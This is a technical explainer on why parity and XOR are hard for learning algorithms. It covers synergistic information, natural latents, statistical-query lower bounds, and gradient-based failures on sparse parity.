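# Learning Parity and Representing XOR: Do Neural Networks Miss Information That Only Combinations Carry?

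## Parity, XOR and information that only a combination carries

The parity of a set of bits indicates whether an odd number of them are 1. Computer scientists use it as a standard hard case for learning algorithms, including neural networks, because no smaller group of the bits provides any information about the parity.

Two fair coins can show how a combination carries information that neither part carries alone. Before anyone looks, the probability that the coins landed the same way is one half. Someone who sees only one of them, whichever it is, should still give it one half, since the other coin is as likely to match as not. Someone who sees both coins knows whether they match.

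If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the opposite statement, that the coins landed differently, is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two bits. It is written a⊕b and equals 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1.

| a | b | a⊕b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Synergistic and redundant information

Mutual information puts numbers on what each coin reveals. It is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

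I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Let Y be a⊕b, and let X be a alone. Each of the four pairs of values (a, Y) has probability 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so every logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0 and the mutual information is 0 bits. The same holds for b. Now let X be the pair (a, b). Four combinations of inputs and output can occur, each with probability 1/4. Each pair of inputs has probability 1/4 and each output value has probability 1/2, so the ratio inside each logarithm is 1/4 ÷ (1/4 × 1/2) = 2, and the mutual information is 1 bit, which is all the information in Y.

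Two copies of one bit behave in the opposite way. If Y is a coin toss and a and b are both copies of Y, each alone gives 1 bit of information about Y. Together they still give 1 bit, because the second copy adds nothing.

In *Quantifying Synergistic Information*, Griffith (2014) uses these two systems as his basic examples. Synergistic information about a target is information that a set of variables carries jointly but none carries alone. Information is redundant when several variables each carry it on their own. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) compare synergy to an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Neither letter alone reveals anything about the message. If both letters contain the same plain text, the message is redundant.

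XOR and the copied bit are pure cases. Most systems mix the two kinds, and ordinary mutual information cannot always separate them, as the last two rows of this table show.

| System | Bits from X₁ | Bits from X₂ | Bits from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y is the XOR of X₁ and X₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X₁, X₂ and Y are copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ and X₂ are independent bits, and Y is the pair of them | 1 | 1 | 2 |
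| X₁ = (c, a), X₂ = (c, b), and Y = (c, a⊕b) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the third system, each input supplies a different bit of Y, with no overlap and no synergy. In the fourth, both inputs supply the shared bit c, and only their combination supplies a⊕b. But the three mutual informations are the same in both systems.

Partial information decomposition attempts to distinguish such cases. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split what two sources say about a target into four amounts: redundant information, information unique to each source, and synergy. Mutual information supplies only three equations for these four unknowns, so the method needs a separate definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer defined it as the smallest amount of information that either source gives about each outcome of the target, averaged over outcomes. *A Bivariate Measure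 of Redundant Information* (2012) pointed out early on that this measure compares amounts regardless of whether the sources supply the same bit, so it assigns 1 bit of redundancy to the two independent bits in the third row above.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, with no consensus on a replacement. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that some disagreement is unavoidable, because no decomposition can keep three properties of ordinary information theory at once: amounts are never negative, relabelling a variable's values changes nothing, and information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the information about the other given the first.

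Most of this dispute does not affect XOR. Each input alone gives 0 bits about the output, so if no part can be negative, the redundant and unique parts must all be zero, and the whole bit is synergy.

### Parity of more than two bits

For longer strings, it helps to write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1. XOR then becomes multiplication. For example, 1⊕1 = 0 becomes (−1)(−1) = +1. The parity of any set of bits is their product, which is +1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise.

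The coin argument also applies here. If someone knows every relevant bit but one, the missing bit is still a fair coin flip, and it decides the sign of the product. The known bits therefore give no information about the answer, even when they are nineteen of the twenty bits in a parity.

Experiments on neural networks mostly use sparse parity, a version of the parity task that includes irrelevant bits. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) describes this task, written (n, k). Each example is a string of n random bits, and its label is the product of k of them. The same k positions matter in every example, and the learner has to find them from labelled examples. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions.

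When the inputs are uniform, meaning that every string of bits is equally likely, a learner cannot find the set piece by piece, by getting one position right, noticing an improvement, and moving on to the next. This is because different parities are orthogonal under uniform inputs, which means that the correlation between them is exactly zero. The correlation between two functions with values ±1 is the average of their product over all inputs.

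The proof is to multiply the two parities together. Any bit that appears in both is squared, and since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, it drops out. This leaves the product of the bits that belong to only one of the two sets, which is +1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works through the sets {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, where only x₃ is left, and x₃ averages to zero.

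If a guess has correlation c with the label, it is right in a fraction (1 + c)/2 of cases, so zero correlation means 50% accuracy. The table below shows this for two guesses at the label x₁x₂x₃. One uses two of the three relevant bits, and the other always answers +1.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Label x₁x₂x₃ | Guess x₁x₂ | Guess +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | right | right |
| + | + | − | − | wrong | wrong |
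| + | − | + | − | right | wrong |
| + | − | − | + | wrong | right |
| − | + | + | − | right | wrong |
| − | + | − | + | wrong | right |
| − | − | + | + | right | right |
| − | − | − | − | wrong | wrong |

Both guesses are right four times out of eight. The guess x₁x₂ is right exactly when x₃ is +1, which happens half the time. As Barak and colleagues note, a learner therefore cannot tell from the accuracy of a guessed set which of its members are correct, unless the whole set is correct.

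This depends on the inputs being uniform. If each bit were independently +1 three times out of four, knowing two of the three bits would help, because guessing x₁x₂ would be right 75% of the time, compared with about 56% for always guessing +1.

### Fourier coefficients

Parities are also the building blocks of every other function of bits. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves that any function of n bits can take the form of a weighted sum of parities, in exactly one way. The weights are the Fourier coefficients of the function. Under uniform inputs, the coefficient for a set S is the correlation between the function and the parity of S:

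f̂(S) = average of f(x) × (product of the bits in S)

The majority vote of three bits makes a useful comparison. Its expansion, which O'Donnell also gives, is

majority(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

On the input (+1, +1, −1), the terms sum to ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, the correct value. The coefficient of x₁ is ½, so a learner that has found only x₁ and uses it as its answer is right 75% of the time. Learning more of the structure improves the answer further, and each bit correlates with the answer on its own.

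For any function with values ±1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Majority spreads that total evenly over four parities, three of which involve a single bit. A parity function puts all of it on one coefficient and has zero everywhere else. A learner that measures only correlations with single bits or pairs of bits will therefore find no correlation in a three-bit parity, however much data it has. Zhao distinguishes whether a simple predictor exists from whether a learning procedure has access to the statistics that identify it. Parity is a very simple predictor, a single product, so the difficulty is entirely in getting access to those statistics.

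### Training and linear probes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which usually start at random values. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it:

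θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, and η for the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

The network's activations are the intermediate numbers its layers compute between input and output. A researcher can test whether they contain information about some property of the input by collecting them for many inputs and training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the property. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and predicts that the property is present if the total exceeds a threshold. The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which reported that linear classifiers separated the classes better at deeper layers of the networks in its experiments.

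Researchers now use probes on large language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bürger and colleagues ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, and trained a classifier on the activations. Using processed activations from layer 12, the classifier recognised true statements in a test set with 94% accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that high probe accuracy means someone can decode the property from the activations. This is only correlational evidence, and whether the network uses the property is a separate causal question.

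### Why a linear classifier fails on XOR

Suppose a probe has access to a and b, each 0 or 1, and nothing else. It answers 1 when w₁a + w₂b + c > 0, for some weights w₁ and w₂ and some constant c. To compute XOR it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- for (0, 0), c ≤ 0
- for (1, 0), w₁ + c > 0
- for (0, 1), w₂ + c > 0
- for (1, 1), w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0

Adding the conditions for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Adding the conditions for (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so no choice of weights works. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and XOR gives opposite corners the same label. No straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

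The probe can still do better than chance. It can compute "a or b" by answering 1 when a + b > ½, which agrees with XOR on every combination except (1, 1). If the four combinations are equally common, this is right in 75% of cases, the most a linear classifier can reach, since none gets all four right. This does not contradict the 0 bits from each input alone, because "a or b" uses both inputs.

So the baseline for an XOR probe on balanced data is 75%, not 50%. This baseline depends on how often each combination occurs. If (1, 1) made up only a tenth of the cases, "a or b" would score 90% without any XOR being present.

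XOR becomes linear once the product ab is available alongside a and b, since a⊕b = a + b − 2ab. For bits, a network can compute ab with a single unit that outputs a + b − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The probe has to be linear because a nonlinear probe could also compute the XOR from a and b, so its success would be little evidence about the network. When a linear probe scores well above the baseline on balanced data, the activations must contain something beyond separate linear representations of a and b.

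A small network can therefore represent XOR easily, but this doesn't show that training will find that representation. There are two reasons for doubt. First, some theorists define natural concepts through natural latents, which are summaries that an observer can still recover when parts of a system are missing, but a parity is lost as soon as one of its bits is hidden. Second, there are theorems about learners that see their data only through statistical queries, which return approximate averages, and for parity almost all of the obvious averages are zero.

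## Why concepts defined by redundancy leave parity out

Natural latents come from a question about translation between minds. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observable variables but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

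For a system of two parts, they prove that Alice has this guarantee exactly when her latent satisfies two conditions. They define the conditions for any number of parts X₁, …, Xₙ. With Λ as the latent, these are:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, the parts are independent of one another. In symbols, P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every i.

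The conditional entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing Xᵢ. If the two conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee also holds approximately.

One of their examples is a gas at equilibrium, where the parts are well-separated chunks of the gas. Every chunk has the same temperature, so any chunk reveals it. Given the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in another. Temperature is therefore a natural latent over the chunks.

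The redundancy condition follows from Bob's freedom to choose his latent. He can use X₁, because someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. He can use X₂ for the same reason. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. A theory built on this guarantee will therefore leave out anything that only a combination of variables carries. This limit applies to what different observers are certain to share, so a particular neural network could still represent a parity.

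### Parity of independent bits

Suppose the parts are n independent fair bits, with n at least 2, and Λ is their parity. Seeing one bit leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about Λ, which is all there was to begin with, so redundancy fails by the largest possible amount.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a less formal account of the theory, mentions a weaker version of redundancy, in which an observer only has to be able to reconstruct the latent without any one part. The average height of a large crowd approximately meets this condition, since leaving out one person hardly changes the average. Parity fails the weaker version as badly as the strict one, because knowing n−1 of the bits still leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the parity.

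Mediation fails as well, because the bits start out independent and learning their parity makes them dependent. For example, if three bits have even parity and the first two are 1 and 0, the third must be 1. Without the parity, the first two bits give no information about the third.

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* gives a formula for the size of this failure. The mediation error is the uncertainty of each part given Λ, added up over the parts, minus the uncertainty of the whole system given Λ:

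error = Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ)

For parity with n of 3 or more, each bit on its own is still uncertain by 1 bit, so the sum is n. The whole string has n−1 bits of uncertainty left, because the last bit follows from the others. The error is therefore 1 bit, however long the string is. (With n = 2 the result is the same, 2 − 1 = 1.)

A constant latent does better, although it carries no information. Both of its errors are 0, because the bits are already independent and a constant can be recovered from any part. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that any two natural latents over the same parts must carry the same information, so the constant is the only natural latent for independent bits, up to relabelling.

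*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, a proposal for learning hierarchies of concepts, describes synergistic information as effectively the opposite of redundant information, because conditioning on synergistic information creates dependence between variables, while conditioning on redundant information removes it.

### Dividing the system differently

The result changes if the bits are not independent and the parts are larger. Suppose that the total parity of a string is always even, and that all even strings are equally likely. With four bits, there are eight such strings. Splitting each string in the middle gives these combinations:

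| First half | Second half | Parity of both halves |
|---|---|---|
| 00 or 11 | 00 or 11 | Even |
| 01 or 10 | 01 or 10 | Odd |

The two halves always have the same parity, so either half reveals it, and redundancy holds exactly. Mediation also holds exactly. If we know that both halves are even, for example, the first half is equally likely to be 00 or 11, whatever the second half is. This shared parity is therefore an exact natural latent between the halves.

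This agrees with Wentworth and Lorell's general test for exact natural latents. One exists when some deterministic constraint links the parts and the parts are independent given its value. Here, the constraint is that the two halves have equal parity.

With more than two blocks, one block no longer determines the parities of the others, and strict redundancy fails. The weaker condition still works, because the parity of any missing block follows from the parities of the remaining blocks. The natural latent is then the full list of block parities. For a string of 100 bits, the size of that list depends on the division:

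| Division of the 100 bits | Latent that satisfies mediation and the weaker redundancy | Size of the latent | Does one block determine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks of 50 | The parity of either block | 1 bit | Yes |
| 10 blocks of 10 | The parities of all ten blocks | 9 bits | No |
| 100 single bits | The whole string | 99 bits | No |

In the last row, the latent compresses nothing, since the string contains only 99 bits of information. No shorter latent would work, because a latent that makes the individual bits independent has to determine every one of them. If it left one undetermined, independence would let that bit take either value while the others stayed the same, and one of the two resulting strings would have odd parity, which never occurs.

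So parity can be a natural latent, but only for some divisions of the system, and a different division gives a different latent. If the four bits are split into x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, the natural latent is x₁⊕x₂. If they are split into x₁x₃ and x₂x₄, it is x₁⊕x₃, and neither latent gives any information about the other. Temperature depends much less on the division. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* notes that in systems such as gases and magnets, many ways of choosing well-separated parts give approximately the same latent.

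Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents can agree on how to divide up what they observe. One defence is that physical space supplies a preferred division, because things interact mainly with their neighbours. That would help two observers settle on the same blocks, but it wouldn't make the parity of a block as stable as a temperature.

### The argument from insensitive functions

Wentworth has another argument for leaving parity out, which does not start from the two conditions. In *$500 Bounty/Prize Problem*, he expects natural abstractions to be insensitive features of the world, because different agents don't have exactly the same data. A feature that depends on every detail would be useless to an agent missing one of them. His example of an insensitive function is a majority vote of many random bits. Someone who doesn't know 10% of the votes can still usually guess the result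 correctly.

He develops the idea in *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, beginning with a gas of billiard balls bouncing around in a box. An observer can measure each ball's position only to a limited number of digits. Because the motion is chaotic, the large-scale behaviour of the gas comes to depend on later and later digits, and eventually on digits that the observer didn't measure.

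The original measurement still provides a great deal of information about the later state, but most of it is about the leading and later digits in combination, with very little about either separately. Wentworth compares this to tossing two coins in secret and telling someone only that they matched. Chaos therefore leaves most of the information in combinations of digits, as with parity, and an observer with limited precision can't use it. Energy is an exception because the gas conserves it. A small error in the initial measurement stays small, so the observer can still predict the energy far into the future.

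Wentworth then argues that functions are typically sensitive in this way. The example is a function with a million input bits and one output bit, where a coin toss sets the output for each possible input. Someone who knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits still knows almost nothing about the output.

Fifty unknown bits leave 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, about a million billion, and a separate coin toss determined the output for each one. With that many tosses, the share of 1s typically differs from one half by only about 1 part in 67 million, so the known bits provide less than a million-billionth of a bit of information about the output.

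Parity is even more sensitive, because one unknown input removes all the information. The table below shows how often the best guess is right when all inputs are fair coins. The majority figures are approximate, and those for random functions are averages over all such functions.

| Unknown inputs out of a million | Majority | Random function | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96% | 75% | 50% |
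| 50 | 99.8% | 50.000001% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The calculation is sound, but it is a weaker guide to which concepts are useful, because it counts every function equally and the functions people want to predict in practice are not a random sample. Wentworth recognises that the insensitive functions are special and asks for a way to characterise them. He has no general definition yet, and says existing results on the least sensitive functions are too narrow for his purpose.

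The argument also depends on some of the inputs being missing. Someone who sees three bits and knows they are the relevant ones can easily compute their parity. In sparse parity, the learner sees every bit but doesn't know which ones to combine, and Wentworth's argument doesn't cover that problem.

### A world that conserves parity

Energy is both conserved and insensitive, which may suggest that the two properties are related. In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader proposed that insensitivity comes from symmetry, as conserved quantities do in physics, and another replied with a counterexample.

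The counterexample is a world made of a long row of fair coins. At each time step, the laws of physics turn over a random set of coins that always contains an even number of them. Each additional coin makes a set half as likely. Turning over an even number of coins can't change whether the number of heads is odd or even, so this world conserves parity, just as a gas conserves energy.

But the parity is not a natural latent over the coins at any one moment. The coins are independent and fair at each step, so the calculation for independent bits still applies, and both conditions fail. The commenter concluded that conservation alone does not make a quantity insensitive.

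Another participant answered that parity seemed to do in this world exactly what energy does in a gas. The commenter pointed out that, at a single moment, all but one of the particles give a good estimate of a gas's energy, whereas all but one of the coins give no information about the parity. The two did not reach agreement, partly because they had different parts in mind. The commenter was treating the coins at one moment as the parts, while the comparison with energy makes more sense if each part is the whole row at a different time.

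If the parts are whole rows, redundancy holds exactly, because an observer can calculate the parity from the row at either time. Mediation holds approximately, and only after several steps. Suppose a row has 100 coins, and each coin turns over with a probability of about one third at each step. After one step, the two rows share about 8 bits of information beyond their common parity. But the correlation between a coin's original and current values shrinks by about two thirds with each step. After ten steps, the rows share less than a ten-millionth of a bit beyond parity.

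By then, the parity is practically the only information the earlier row carries about the later one. This makes it a natural latent between well-separated times, to a very good approximation. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the same account of energy in an isolated gas, where chaos wipes out all other information about the earlier state.

The commenter's point about sensitivity still stands. If an observer reads each of the 100 coins correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, the parity they calculate is right only about 57% of the time, because any odd number of mistakes reverses it. Small, independent errors in measuring the energy of each particle would mostly cancel out in the total. Parity is also sensitive to disturbances from outside the system. Turning over one extra coin reverses it permanently, while one extra collision changes the energy of a large gas only slightly.

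### Dogs and nanomachines

The difficulty with rows of coins also appears with ordinary objects when the parts are small. A reader raised the example of a dog in the comments on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*. No single atom can be identified as part of a dog, since an atom in the same state could equally be part of a cat or an elephant. The reader concluded that "this is a dog" is synergistic information about the atoms, and asked how a theory based on redundancy could account for it.

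The reader conceded that the information from a single atom is not exactly zero. If the animal is in a box of fixed size, finding flesh near the edge makes it somewhat more likely that the animal is an elephant. The comment's other example, a precisely engineered nanomachine, is harder to dismiss. The position of one of its appendages may be compatible with both gathering resources and travelling quickly, so even a fairly large component might give no information about what the whole machine is doing.

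The concept "dog" is much less like a parity than the objection implies. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* points out that nobody has to look at every atom to recognise a dog. The head, a paw or a strand of DNA would be enough. If "dog" worked like the parity of all the atoms, nobody could recognise the animal with its tail covered.

A reply from the team developing natural latents accepted that neither version of redundancy fits the case. The strict version requires a single atom to be enough to identify a dog, which it is not. The weaker version requires only that an observer could ignore one atom and still recognise the dog, although they could ignore far more.

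The reply suggested looking for a condition in between, but explained that the simple form of this idea fails. That form assumes an observer could recognise a dog from most random subsets containing 2% of its atoms. The hope is to prove that the atoms are then nearly independent given that it is a dog, with an error that shrinks as the 2% gets smaller. This fails because XOR can hide information so that it appears only in subsets of a certain size.

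The trick is easiest to see with three variables, any two of which should reveal a secret bit s. Choose three random bits, p, q and r, and distribute them as follows:

| Variable | Contents |
|---|---|
| First | p, q |
| Second | p⊕s, r |
| Third | q⊕s, r⊕s |

Each variable on its own contains only random bits, but any two contain a matching pair, such as p and p⊕s, whose XOR is the secret s. The same method works for larger groups if every possible group has its own set of random bits.

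The number of bits grows very quickly, though. With 100 variables and groups of ten, each variable belongs to about 1.7 trillion groups and needs a bit for each. The reply therefore suggested that the 2% condition might work if the variables were limited to a reasonable size.

Such a limit would have to be very strict, because a far less demanding method has the same effect. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* discusses Shamir's scheme, a cryptographic method for dividing a secret into shares. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single share is compatible with every possible secret, because a line can run from that point to any height on the axis.

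Curves of higher degree require more shares to recover the secret. Using arithmetic on a finite set of 128 values, the scheme can produce 100 shares of 7 bits each, such that any ten determine the secret but any nine give no information about it. Given the secret, the shares are far from independent, because nine of them determine the rest. So mediation fails badly even though the variables are small and any 10% of them are enough to recover the secret.

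Random subsets are a poor match for real objects in any case. A short passage from a book often reveals its topic, while the same number of letters picked at random may reveal very little. In an animal, a small region that contains DNA is more informative than the same number of scattered atoms. But for the nanomachine, a few atoms from different components could reveal more than a whole appendage would. No fixed percentage would suit all of these cases.

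### Proposed repairs

One possible fix is to observe the system repeatedly. A film of a dog shows a dog in every frame, so "this is a dog" is redundant across the frames even though it is not redundant across the atoms. Parity became a natural latent through the same change, when the parts were taken to be different times. The reader who raised the dog example found this fix unambitious, because many concepts seem to be about how the parts of a system fit together at one moment.

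*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* proposes a hierarchy instead. For every subset of the variables, its procedure computes a new variable that contains the subset's synergistic information. It adds these new variables to the original ones, then looks for information that several variables in the combined set share. This works for Shamir's scheme because every group of ten shares yields a variable containing the same secret, so the secret becomes redundant across the new variables.

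The concept of a dog would be a natural latent over higher-level features such as DNA, skull shape and bark. Each feature depends on a combination of smaller parts, and we can tell what kind of animal we have from any one of the features. A similar hierarchy might work for the nanomachine, where we would infer the state of each module from its atoms and the state of the machine from its modules.

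The features are redundant only for an observer who already knows that the object is an ordinary animal, since a head that looks like a dog's might otherwise belong to a statue. On this account, "this is an ordinary animal" is synergistic information, and learning it makes the features redundant. The string with even parity is an example. If all the bits are independent, the parities of the two halves are unrelated, but once an observer learns that the total parity is even, the two parities must be equal.

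The hierarchy has a serious drawback, which the post acknowledges. Two independent bits contain 2 bits of information, but adding their XOR as a third variable produces a 3-bit description. Twenty independent bits have 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, each with its own parity, so the procedure would create over a million variables to describe 20 bits. It would find no redundancy to remove, because no two of these parities share any information. The post suggests that the additional information may describe the structure of the system, and so may not be counted twice, but it presents this as a recent idea that could be wrong.

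In the comments on that post, Daniel C suggests defining redundancy over groups of variables that can overlap. For example, a latent might be recoverable from X₁ and X₂ together, and from X₂ and X₃ together, but not from X₂ alone. This definition fits the dog, since many different groups of atoms are enough to identify it. It still excludes the parity of independent bits, because parity can be recovered only from the complete set.

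Another commenter saw no need to give synergy a special place in the theory. Condensation, a framework that readers of the post considered similar to the theory, handles such cases by giving more approximate results. The commenter also suggested representing an XOR without extra complexity by treating the output as an effect of the two inputs, so that a model would store the inputs and the rule that connects them to the output. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* treats synergy as too important a feature of reality to ignore, and its writer replied that the causal link was inelegant but workable.

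The 100-bit string with even parity contains 99 bits of information. A model that treats all the bits as independent uses 100 bits to describe it, an error of only 1 bit. That error may be acceptable if real data contains little structure of this kind. But the model will predict the last bit with 50% accuracy, even though the other 99 bits determine it.

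## What statistical-query theorems prove about learning parity

Different parities are uncorrelated, so when a learner uses only averages over the data, a nearly correct guess scores no better than any other wrong guess. Statistical-query theorems use this fact to prove a minimum number of averages that any such learner needs. They matter for neural networks because a gradient is an average over the data.

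### The statistical-query model

Michael Kearns introduced statistical queries in 1998 as a way to design learning algorithms that tolerate errors in their data. In *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, Reyzin (2020) surveys the work that followed. The learner never sees an example. Instead, it chooses a function q of an input x and its label y, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. It then receives some number v that satisfies

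|v − average of q(x, y)| ≤ τ

The average is over all possible inputs, and v can be any number in this range, including the one least helpful to the learner. For example, the query q(x, y) = x₁y measures the correlation between the label and the first bit. The answer is within τ of ½ for a three-bit majority and within τ of 0 for a three-bit parity.

The tolerance represents the error in estimating an average from a limited sample. *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (2016) treats a query with tolerance τ as equivalent to 1/τ² examples, so a tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to 100 examples and 0.01 to 10,000.

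A learner that relies only on averages can correct for random label errors. If a random tenth of the labels are wrong, every correlation with the label shrinks to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of its true value, so a learner that knows the error rate can recover the true value by dividing by 0.8. Kearns proved that any efficient statistical-query algorithm can be converted in this way into one that learns from randomly mislabelled examples.

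### Proof of the lower bound

Suppose the inputs are uniform and the label is the parity of a hidden set S, which contains k of the n positions. Write χ_S(x) for the product of the bits in S. Because the label is always +1 or −1, any query splits into two parts:

q(x, y) = g(x) + y·h(x)

where g(x) = ½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] and h(x) = ½[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)]. Substituting χ_S(x) for y and taking the average gives

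average of q = average of g + ĥ(S)

The first term doesn't depend on the hidden set S, and the learner could compute it without labels. All the information about S is in the second term, which is the Fourier coefficient of h at S. Reyzin credits this way of splitting a query to Bshouty and Feldman, who used it for target functions in general.

Next, we bound the number of sets that can have a large coefficient. By Parseval's theorem, the squares of all the Fourier coefficients of h add up to the average of h², which is at most 1 because h lies between −1 and 1. If N sets have coefficients larger than τ in absolute value, the squares of those coefficients add up to more than Nτ², so N is less than 1/τ².

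Now suppose that the learner always receives the average of g as its answer. This answer is within the tolerance for every set whose coefficient is τ or smaller, so the learner can rule out fewer than 1/τ² sets with each query. Choosing later queries in the light of earlier answers doesn't help, because the answers are the same for all the sets that remain. To be certain of S, the learner has to rule out every set but one. If C(n, k) is the number of possible sets, the number of queries Q must satisfy

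Q ≥ τ² × (C(n, k) − 1)

A learner does no better if it only has to make a prediction whose correlation with the label is above τ, which for τ = 0.1 means an accuracy of just over 55%. Any prediction has a correlation that large with fewer than 1/τ² parities, so making it counts as at most one extra query. Reyzin gives a more general theorem, which Avrim Blum and colleagues published in 1994, for any collection of functions with very small correlations between them.

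A learner can test several sets with one query, but the query then needs more examples. For example, let h be the majority vote of the three products x₁x₂x₃, x₄x₅x₆ and x₇x₈x₉. From the expansion of the majority function, the average of y·h(x) is ½ if the hidden set is any one of these triples, and 0 if it is any other triple. A direct test of one triple has an average of 1 when the guess is correct. The combined test has to detect a signal half as large, which requires half the tolerance and therefore about four times as many examples. Since it covers only three sets, it saves nothing compared with testing them separately.

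### The bound in numbers

A learner that isn't restricted to averages needs very few examples to identify the hidden set. The parity of a wrong set matches the label on half of all inputs, so each correctly labelled example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. The table compares the number of examples that could in principle distinguish the sets with the number of queries the theorem requires.

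| Task | Possible sets | Examples needed in principle | Tolerance | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 50, k = 3 | 19,600 | About 15 | 0.1 | 196 |
| n = 50, k = 3 | 19,600 | About 15 | 0.01 | 2 |
| n = 100, k = 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | About 44 | 0.01 | 1.7 billion |
| n = 100, any k | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | About 100 | 0.01 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

The 15 examples are borderline, since an average of 0.6 wrong sets would still fit them all. With 25 examples, the chance that any wrong set fits them all is below 0.1%.

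The second row shows that the bound can be very weak. At a tolerance of 0.01, the proof allows for a single query that tests almost 10,000 sets, but two queries may not be enough in practice. The obvious method, asking for the correlation between the label and each possible parity in turn, works at any tolerance below ½ but can take 19,599 queries.

The bound is easier to interpret as a minimum on the total amount of data. If each query uses 1/τ² new examples, then Q queries use Q/τ² examples, and this total must be at least about C(n, k) whatever the tolerance. Reyzin also describes a version of the model in which the learner receives the true average of a fresh random sample, instead of the least helpful answer within the tolerance. Ke Yang proved in 2005 that the total number of examples in this version must still grow at least in proportion to the number of uncorrelated functions, so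 the difficulty of parity does not come from assuming unhelpful answers.

A small parity can still be learned. A computer can check 19,600 sets almost instantly, and for k = 3 the number of sets grows only as the cube of n. The theorem rules out methods much faster than exhaustive search, which is a serious obstacle only when k is large.

The same obstacle affects any class of functions that includes many parities. Reyzin gives the example of decision trees, which reach an answer by testing one bit after another. A tree with seven tests can compute the parity of three bits by testing the first bit, then the second on each branch, then the third. A tree with 1,023 tests can compute the parity of ten bits, and there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose those ten from 1,023 inputs. Statistical-query algorithms therefore can't learn decision trees efficiently in general.

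### Gradients as statistical queries

The gradient of the loss with respect to any one parameter is the average of a function of x and y over the examples. If the function's values lie between −1 and 1, estimating this average to within τ is a statistical query.

Each step provides one such query per parameter. A network with 10,000 parameters and gradients accurate to within 0.01 would need at least 173,000 steps to learn a ten-bit parity among 100 bits. For a three-bit parity among 50 bits, at a tolerance of 0.1, the table's lower bound is 196 queries, and the same network gets 10,000 in its first step. The theorem therefore places no real limit on how quickly a network of this size could learn the smaller task.

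Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, applied the argument directly to gradients. For a network with output p(x) and squared loss ½(p(x) − y)², the gradient at a given setting of the parameters is

average of p(x)∇p(x) − average of χ_S(x)∇p(x)

where ∇p(x) lists how the output changes with each parameter. The first term is the same for every hidden set. The second consists of Fourier coefficients, one for each parameter, all at the set S.

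Parseval's theorem limits the sum of the squares of these coefficients over all the possible sets. Dividing by the number of sets gives the average over targets. If there are M possible parities, and G² is the average squared length of ∇p(x), then

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/M

For a three-bit parity among 50 bits, changing the hidden set typically moves the gradient by no more than G/140. For ten bits among 100, the limit is about G/4,200,000. These limits apply to a network of any size or design whose output is differentiable in its parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved the same bound for a family of classification losses. In their experiments on random parities, a one-hidden-layer network stayed at chance once the inputs reached about 30 bits.

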